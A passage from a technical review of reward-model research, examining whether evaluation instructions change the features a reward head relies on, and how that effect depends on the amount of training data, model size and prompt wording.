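Published reward models differ in many ways, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons, loss and LoRA settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start of training, narrowed, and leveled off about a third of the way through without closing. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, more data reduced the gap, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built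 on a third backbone, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000.

These controlled runs are good evidence that reward models rely on features from pretraining and that preference data only partly override them. They make the feature claim more plausible, because an instruction that made some pretrained features more prominent could affect the head similarly. But two backbones differ in far more than an instruction can change, and the experiment measured scores for single words without inspecting the heads. The same design could test evaluation instructions by comparing two input formats on one backbone.

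### A feature can be readable without being used

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on the last-token representations of frozen reward models to predict six properties of a response: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. On the easier version of the benchmark, average accuracy was 75.2% for the baseline Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 79.6% for a reward model that its developers trained from the same backbone on a large preference dataset. Accuracy rose from 80.4% to 90.9% on harmlessness, but only from 69.4% to 72.6% on correctness.

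The comparison suggests that most of this information was already readable before large-scale preference training. However, the paper also describes its baselines as models with some preference training, so the comparison may understate what such training adds. The complexity scores are also doubtful because five different reward models scored exactly 90.9%, as they would if the classifier always chose the more common label.

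A classifier of this kind also finds its own direction, which may differ from the one the reward head uses. Wang, Huo and colleagues used a second method to try to identify what the head relies on. They grouped representations into clusters for each property and measured how close a new response was to the cluster centres. For instance, the reward for a response near the harmlessness centres would depend mostly on harmlessness.

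That calculation does not use the head direction. Replacing the head with a random one would change every reward but none of the distances, so the distances cannot show what the head reads. They may still be a useful measure of confidence. When the researchers discarded responses far from every centre during reinforcement learning, the chatbot's win rate rose from about 57% to 62.5%.

### Scoring each head on both inputs

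None of these studies compares a head trained with an evaluation instruction to one trained without it, and no other published study appears to. Xue trained both kinds of reward model but did not compare their heads.

The comparison would be simplest with a frozen backbone. Let d be the difference between two responses' representations with plain input, and d′ the difference with an instruction. Let w and w′ be the heads trained on each. Scoring both heads on both kinds of representation splits the overall change in the score difference into two parts:

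w′·d′ − w·d = w·(d′ − d) + (w′ − w)·d′

The first part is the instruction's effect on a fixed head, which the representation claim concerns. The second is the effect of training the head on instructed input. Even if both parts are large, the heads may rely on the same features. In the earlier example with quality and length, training on ample data produced the heads (11, 0.85) and (2.2, 0.85). For a short, good response compared with a long, poor one, d is (0.2, −1) and d′ is (1, −1). The first part is +8.8 and the second is −8.8, so they cancel.

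A researcher could allow for such changes of scale or direction by using unlabeled responses to fit a linear map from plain to instructed representations. If the instructed head, w′, scored the mapped representations much as it scored the real instructed ones, the information it uses would already be linearly readable from plain input. Comparing those scores with those of the plain head, w, would show whether w uses the same information. If training has changed the backbones, the researcher should instead give each complete reward model both kinds of input.

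### Low cosines with similar scores

Comparing w and w′ by their cosine is easier but can mislead, as it did with the judging probes. Suppose the representation has two entries, correctness and detail, and the heads are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their cosine is zero. Suppose also that correct responses are usually more detailed, and that across ordinary pairs the differences in the two entries have the same spread and a correlation of 0.95. The two heads' score differences then also have a correlation of 0.95. If the differences follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the heads rank about 90% of pairs the same way.

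For differences that average zero, the correlation between two heads' score differences is

wᵀΣw′ / √(wᵀΣw × w′ᵀΣw′)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the difference vectors. The cosine is the special case in which all entries vary independently and by the same amount.

The heads in this example read different features. If the correct response is less detailed than the wrong one, a difference of (1, −1), one head gives the higher score to the correct response and the other gives it to the wrong response.

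Two heads can also have a low cosine without any such disagreement. Suppose the head's input has two entries, and the second never differs between two responses to the same prompt. The heads (1, 0) and (1, 5) then have a cosine of about 0.2 but give identical score differences. Li and colleagues prove that, without a penalty on large weights, the loss does not change when the head's weights move at right angles to all the training differences. Training can therefore leave a head's random initial weights unchanged in those directions. For a fair baseline, a researcher could train several heads on the same input with different random seeds and different halves of the data, then check whether the instructed and plain heads differ by more than these do.

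### Controlled edits and interventions

Pairs that separate correlated features give a more direct test. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) collected correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. They had a language model expand the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model that ignored length should prefer the correct solution equally often whether or not it had been expanded. None of the five reward models they tested did. An older one favoured long solutions, while several newer ones penalised them, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for length.

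The same triplets would work for heads trained with and without an instruction. The useful measure is the effect of length relative to the effect of correctness, since the overall scale of a head's scores doesn't affect its rankings. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) plots reward against length for mathematical answers, which is weaker evidence because harder problems may need longer solutions. It would also make sense to edit several features, because reducing reliance on length can increase reliance on correlated features, such as sycophancy and expressed confidence, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026).

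Edits can leave traces, so the test needs harmless edits as a control. When Li and colleagues inserted a single error into a caption, their reward heads scored the original higher at least 93% of the time. When the edit kept the caption true, the head of their two-billion-parameter model scored the original higher only 51% of the time, so it was not just detecting edits. But their heads could not pick out the most truthful of 16 real captions, so a head can be sensitive to a feature in edited pairs without relying on it much in ordinary ones.

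Interventions on the representation test reliance in another way. Fein and colleagues took the average difference between long and short correct solutions as a length direction p, scaled it to length one, and removed it from every representation before the head read it:

h_new = h − (p·h)p

In the older model, the rank correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method also reduced biases about expressed uncertainty and, in some models, about the position of an answer. It did not work for sycophancy, because it reduced agreement with users who were right as well as with users who were mistaken. Removing a direction is therefore informative only when that direction separates the feature from others that the head should use.

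A researcher could compare two heads by estimating the length direction separately in the plain and instructed representations, removing it from each, and counting how many rankings change. If more rankings changed for the plain head, that would suggest it relied more on length, provided that correctness was still equally readable after the removal.

Patching could then show where the instruction has its effect. The researcher would run the same response with and without a preceding instruction, then copy the vectors at the response tokens from the instructed run into the plain one. Both runs contain the same response tokens, which avoids the mismatched words in Nadaf's test. If the copied vectors reproduced most of the change in ranking, the instruction would be acting mainly by changing how the backbone encodes the response. Otherwise, more of its effect would come from the last token attending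 directly to the instruction.

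## Whether the advantage lasts with more data and larger models

The result of comparing two heads applies to one backbone and one amount of training data. An instruction that matters a lot with 500 comparisons and a small backbone could matter little with 500,000 comparisons and a large backbone. More evidence exists about the effect of data than about the effect of model size, and nearly all of it concerns accuracy rather than the features that a head reads.

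### A faster start or a higher ceiling

Xue tested PIRA against the plain reward model with several amounts of training data. PIRA's gains were largest with 100 to 1,000 comparisons. With 500 comparisons from HH, for example, it was 9 points more accurate. From 10,000 comparisons onward, its lead was smaller and fairly constant.

An instruction could produce a lead like this by making learning faster or by raising the accuracy that training eventually reaches. A common formula for learning curves separates the two:

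error = E + A / N^α

Suppose a reward model's error rate after training on N labelled comparisons is E + A·N^(−α), where E is the error that remains however large N becomes, and A and α determine how quickly the rest disappears. If E = 0.30, A = 2 and α = 0.5 for a model without an evaluation instruction, it is about 61% accurate with 500 comparisons. An instruction that halves A has the same effect as four times as many labels. It raises accuracy by 4.5 points with 500 comparisons, 1 point with 10,000 and 0.3 points with 100,000. If the instruction instead lowers E by 0.03, accuracy rises by 3 points at every amount of data.

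Xue's results look like a mixture of the two, but the lasting part of the advantage need not come from the instruction. The curves compare the plain model with all of PIRA, including its two kinds of averaging, which reduce noise at any amount of data. Averaging accounted for more than a third of PIRA's gain on SHP, so it could explain a good part of a small lasting lead.

The early lead in Xue's runs may also be due to shorter training. Two passes through 500 comparisons take a twentieth as many steps as two passes through 10,000, so the plain head may have needed more steps rather than more labels. Shorter training can't explain every such result, because Tillman and Mossing also found the largest benefit with few labels, using probes that do not have this problem.

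Another of Xue's comparisons gives some evidence about longer training. It applied WARM, an earlier method that averages the weights of several reward models, to checkpoints from the first, second and third passes through the data. WARM raised the plain model's average accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.2 points, depending on the backbone. Adding the instruction to WARM raised it by a further 3.6 to 4.8 points and helped in all 24 combinations of backbone and dataset. A third pass evidently did not make the plain model as accurate as the one with the instruction, although averaging with earlier checkpoints may hide some of the third pass's effect.

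The plain model's ceiling may also result from Xue's settings, which let the backbone change very little in short runs. Yang and colleagues found that extra data help a frozen backbone much less than an adapted one, so an instruction could raise the ceiling for a frozen backbone and do nothing for one that trains freely. The best evidence against this is the InternLM2 reward model, whose prompts still helped when it was trained on up to 2.4 million comparisons with a higher learning rate for the backbone. But those prompts also identified the kind of data, which would help regardless of the number of labels.

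Other work also finds that plain reward models do badly with little data, and an instruction is only one remedy. *RM-Distiller* (2026) reports that a standard Bradley–Terry model gets much worse when the training set shrinks to 1,000 instructions. A model that uses a generative language model as its teacher learns more from each example and stays accurate.

### How many labelled examples a prompt is worth

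The idea of measuring a prompt's value in labelled examples is older than PIRA. Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters) on eight language tasks, using between 10 examples and the full dataset (about 393,000 examples for the largest task). They compared a version that read plain text and had a new head with one that read the text with a prompt, such as "Based on the previous passage" followed by a question, and answered "Yes" or "No" through the pretrained output layer. Training lasted at least 250 steps, even with few examples.

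Le Scao and Rush measured how many more examples the plain version needed to reach each accuracy level that both versions achieved, then averaged over the levels. The result mixes the effect of the prompt's text with that of the output layer, whose rows for "Yes" and "No" already carry meaning from pretraining.

A control partly separates these effects by keeping the prompt but replacing the answer words with random first names. The output layer then starts with directions unrelated to the task, much like a new scalar head. The table gives the advantage over the plain version, measured in labelled examples.

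| Task | Prompt with real answer words | Prompt with random names |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one text imply another?) | 3,506 | 3,355 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 752 | 453 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 282 | −122 |
| CB (does one text imply another?) | 90 | 12 |
| WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | −424 | −70 |

The prompt's text accounted for nearly all of the benefit on MNLI and more than half on BoolQ. On RTE, the prompt helped only when it was used with its real answer words. A prompt's text can therefore help a readout that starts with no useful direction learn faster, but not reliably, even across tasks as similar as MNLI and RTE.

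Le Scao and Rush assumed that the two curves would meet with enough data. In their experiments, the prompted version usually stayed ahead, but the same saving in examples brought a smaller gain in accuracy on large datasets, because 3,500 extra examples add almost nothing to a dataset of 390,000 compared with one of 500.

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested whether the advantage came from the prompt's meaning. They wrote more than 30 templates for deciding whether one text implies another. Some described the task, some asked for a different task, such as spotting sports news, and some contained an irrelevant remark about boiling fish flakes. With up to 256 training examples, models learned as fast from irrelevant templates as from those that described the task, and often as fast from those that asked for a different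 one. They usually did much worse with no added text. With all 2,490 RTE training examples, fine-tuning reached similar accuracy with or without prompts.

The pattern held across model sizes, from ALBERT, with 235 million parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion, although GPT-3 was given its 16 examples in the input rather than trained on them. The one exception was the largest instruction-tuned model, T0++, which performed differently with each kind of template when it had no examples. Even so, it scored 78% when the template asked whether the text was grammatical, the same as with one template that properly described the task.

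The choice of answer words mattered much more than the template. With 32 examples, ALBERT was 22 points more accurate when "yes" meant yes than when "yes" and "no" were swapped. A reward model with a new scalar head has no answer words, so it could benefit only from the added text. In these experiments, having some text mattered more than its content. A plain reward-model input resembles the templates with no added text, so any filler might produce part of PIRA's early lead.

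These models are old, but Poulis and colleagues found that probes on much newer ones transferred better between tasks when a question about correctness was added than when meaningless words were. Newer results also confirm that the benefit depends on the task. *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings* (2025) added a classification prompt before taking the last-token vector. Emotion classification improved substantially, to 42.8%, while toxic comment detection hardly improved, to 63.2%. Fine-tuning on pairs that a language model generated from each task's labelled data gave 49.8% and 68.9%, so the prompt did not replace learning from labels.

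An advantage that lasts on one dataset might disappear on a broader one. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) cites several findings that probes stop improving past some amount of data, while adding new kinds of data keeps helping. A plain reward model whose accuracy has levelled off on HH could still learn a lot from other kinds of comparisons.

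### PIRA from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters

PIRA's advantage seems to grow with model size and then shrink somewhat. Its average gain over the plain model is 4.0 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, 6.3 on Qwen2.5-7B and 4.9 on Llama-2-13B.

Most of the growth in PIRA's advantage with model size comes from HH-cleaned, where PIRA gained 2.0 points with the smaller Qwen model and 13.6 with the larger one. Without that dataset, the average gains are 4.4 and 4.9 points for the two Qwen models and about 4.2 for Llama-2-13B. Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, which are similar in size to Qwen2.5-7B, gained less, at 2.7 and 3.5 points. The gain therefore depends more on model family than on size between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters.

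The comparisons that add only the instruction are more informative. Each cell gives the average gain for Qwen2.5-1.5B, then Qwen2.5-7B.

| What changes | All six datasets | Without HH-cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model to full PIRA | 4.0 / 6.3 | 4.4 / 4.9 |
| Instruction added to Thomas | 3.6 / 4.6 | 4.3 / 3.1 |
| Instruction added to WARM | 3.9 / 4.8 | 4.2 / 3.7 |

The instruction's effect seems to grow with model size when HH-cleaned is included and to shrink when it is excluded. Neither trend is convincing. If the other datasets are about as noisy as Xue reports HH-cleaned to be, the change in the effect between the two sizes has a standard error of about a point.

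On HH-cleaned, PIRA's advantage did grow with model size. The plain model's accuracy was nearly the same at both sizes (62.6% and 63.4%), while PIRA's rose from 64.6% to 77.0%. The larger backbone may have an ability that the instruction brings out and the smaller one lacks, though the smaller model gained more than the larger one on the original HH data (7.4 points against 6.2), which is odd if it lacked the ability to judge such conversations.

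PIRA on the 1.5-billion-parameter backbone also beat the plain model on the 7-billion-parameter one, by 66.1% to 63.5%. The plain model gained only 1.4 points from having nearly five times as many parameters. PIRA may be worth more than that increase in size, but it is at least as likely that the plain model gained less from the added size than it should have.

### Probes on models with up to 123 billion parameters

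Maiya and colleagues covered a much wider range of model sizes, including seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 123 billion. They compared sizes only within a family, because the relationship between size and performance differed between families.

An unsupervised probe on a small model almost always judged text better than a much larger model of the same family that gave its verdict in the usual way. The probe beat the model's own verdict for every model except Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the smallest tested. Supervised probes also outperformed fine-tuned judges at all three sizes of Gemma 2, from 2 to 27 billion parameters.

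Much of the information needed to judge a response can therefore be read linearly from quite small models, at least with a judging prompt. Larger models may be better at stating a verdict, but a scalar head's score doesn't depend on that skill. Even if larger models generally respond better to judging prompts, their scalar heads may not benefit as much.

Size did affect how early in the backbone the judgement became prominent. On chatbot responses, the F1 score of unsupervised probes jumped from about 0.5 to about 0.8 partway through, and within a model family the jump came earlier in larger models. Supervised probes improved smoothly and were close to their best 40% to 50% of the way through. A head trained on plenty of labels depends less on prominence, so this advantage of size should also matter most when labels are few.

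The experiments include no unprompted probes for comparison, so they cannot show whether the prompt matters more or less in larger models. An instruction might become redundant if a larger backbone assesses responses without one, or more useful if the backbone follows it better.

### Whether larger models depend less on wording

Research on prompt sensitivity does little to answer this question because it mostly measures how a model reacts to changes that should make no difference, such as a synonym or a new separator. A reward model that ignored its instruction would pass such a test perfectly. Low sensitivity is therefore a good sign only if the model's scores still change when the criterion does.

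The broadest evidence that sensitivity falls as models get larger comes from *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studied 50 open models on multiple-choice questions. Its method splits a model's log odds for the right answer into contributions from groups of words. In "He is a green hand", for example, "green" and "hand" form a group because together they mean a beginner. The study measured how much these contributions changed when small details of the prompt's format changed, on a scale with a maximum of 2.

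Within each series, larger models were steadier. Instruction-tuned models were steadier than base models, and ordinary models steadier than mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. But even the steadiest of the 50 models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 1.27, the score that would result if a typical contribution fell to less than a quarter of its size. In the examples that Qin and colleagues examined, 60% to 80% of the important contributions changed sign or changed greatly in size even when the answer stayed the same.

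That result closely parallels the feature claim, since the output is the same but depends on the input differently. It also suggests that increasing model size has limited benefit, because larger models were steadier mainly in contributions from a few words, while contributions from many words stayed unstable. A judgement about a whole response probably depends on many words.

In other studies, sensitivity to the prompt varies less regularly with model size. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), rewording a prompt could improve the performance of Llama 3 8B by up to 5.5% and that of the 70B version by only 2.8%, but the most sensitive model was Command R+, which is larger than both. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) varied the format of questions about images. The deviation in accuracy fell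 from 7.1 to 2.6 points between the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, but rose from 3.9 to 5.9 points between a smaller Gemma 3 model and the 27-billion-parameter one. *Promptception* (2025) found that a one-billion-parameter model was very sensitive, while models with 8 and 38 billion parameters were about equally stable. It also found GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro more sensitive than mid-sized open models, and attributes this to training that makes them follow instructions strictly.

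The test closest to reward modelling is in robotics. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, had models that process images and text score recordings of a robot from 1 to 5 for progress towards a stated goal. They reworded the goal without changing its meaning. The table gives the percentage of recordings that a model scored as a failure under one wording and a success under another. The last column covers rewordings that turn an action into a goal state or the reverse.

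| Model | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Action to goal, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 15.3 | 19.2 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32B | 13.6 | 15.0 | 19.3 |
| Qwen3-VL, 235B | 20.3 | 22.8 | 25.7 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 11.9 | 16.2 | 20.7 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 17.8 | 29.3 | 32.1 |
| RoboReward, 4B | 3.4 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| RoboReward, 8B | 3.4 | 10.2 | 11.4 |

Larger general models were no more consistent, though the largest Qwen3-VL's poor result may reflect its mixture-of-experts architecture. The two RoboReward models, trained to score robot recordings, were far more consistent despite being small. Jeung and colleagues also trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL with a penalty for scoring the same recording differently under different wordings. This cut its contradiction rate in the last column from 20.0% to 5.7%.

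A contradiction of this kind doesn't necessarily change a ranking, since a new wording may raise every score by the same amount. But across 11 models, those with fewer contradictions ranked pairs of recordings more accurately, with a correlation of −0.89. Some of that correlation may arise only because better models do better on both measures.

A model trained to score can still be sensitive to rewording. *reWordBench* (2025) shows a 27-billion-parameter reward model, one of the best on RewardBench at the time, reversing its preference when a few words of its input change. Training reward models to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the accuracy lost to rewording on one difficult part of RewardBench. Both results suggest that the training objective affects this sensitivity more than model size does. The type of readout may matter too. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*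 (2025) found that models answering through the pretrained output layer were more sensitive to wording than models with a new classification head.

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) reports that in small Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 models, changing the second half of a prompt template moved the representation more than changing the first half. The reverse was true in larger models, with the switch at four billion parameters in Qwen1.5. A prefix such as PIRA's might therefore have more influence in a larger backbone. But the measured movement includes any shift that both responses share.

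### Why there is no scaling law yet

An evaluation instruction could plausibly improve a reward model with 70 billion parameters or more when labels are few, but the size of the gain is unknown. Xue tested no model above 13 billion parameters. At 70 billion, the nearest comparison is between the yes-or-no and Bradley–Terry models of Wang, Zeng and colleagues, which also differ in their readout and loss.

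Xue's results cannot be extrapolated to larger models. The five backbones come from four families, and only Qwen2.5 appears at more than one size, with two sizes that are too few to establish a trend. The main experiments also used the same learning rates for all four backbones, but an AdamW step moves each head weight by about the same amount however many weights the head has. The larger head of Qwen2.5-7B therefore moves about 1.5 times as far per step as the head of Qwen2.5-1.5B, so some of the apparent effect of size could be an effect of learning rate.

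*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) shows how tuning methods can obscure the effect of size. Sadrieh trained two Llama and two Qwen models on many wordings of each task. Answers to a given example varied much less across wordings in the two models with eight billion parameters than in the two with about one billion or fewer. The gap between the best and worst wording was also smaller in the larger Llama model than in the smaller one (21.7 points, down from 28.7), but it was wider in the larger Qwen model. However, Sadrieh fully fine-tuned the small models and used LoRA on the large ones. In the larger Qwen model, LoRA did not cover the output layer, which Sadrieh suspects explains that model's unusual results.

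The measure of sensitivity matters because comparing average accuracies misses the effect of wordings that suit some examples and not others. Sadrieh found that this effect accounted for an average of 54% of the variation within examples. The thesis also cites an earlier study in which the spread across prompts rose slightly between the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 while average performance improved.

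A proper test would resemble the one in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), which trained probes on six datasets with up to a million examples each and ran every combination of dataset, model, probe and number of labels with three random seeds. Each test set has 36,000 examples. At 70% accuracy, that gives a standard error of about a quarter of a percentage point, small enough to detect the modest lasting lead that Xue describes.

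A similar experiment for reward models could use the seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 and four inputs: plain text, PIRA's template without an instruction, the template with irrelevant text, and the template with an evaluation instruction. With frozen backbones, researchers would compute each representation once and could then train heads on any number of labels with little compute. Fitting E and A separately for each input and size would show whether the instruction speeds up learning or raises the limit on accuracy, and how each effect changes with size. Researchers could then repeat the experiment at a few sizes with full fine-tuning to see whether training the backbone removes the instruction's advantage. Adding pairs that separate correctness from length would also test whether the instruction changes which features the head reads, even with enough data that the heads no longer differ in accuracy.
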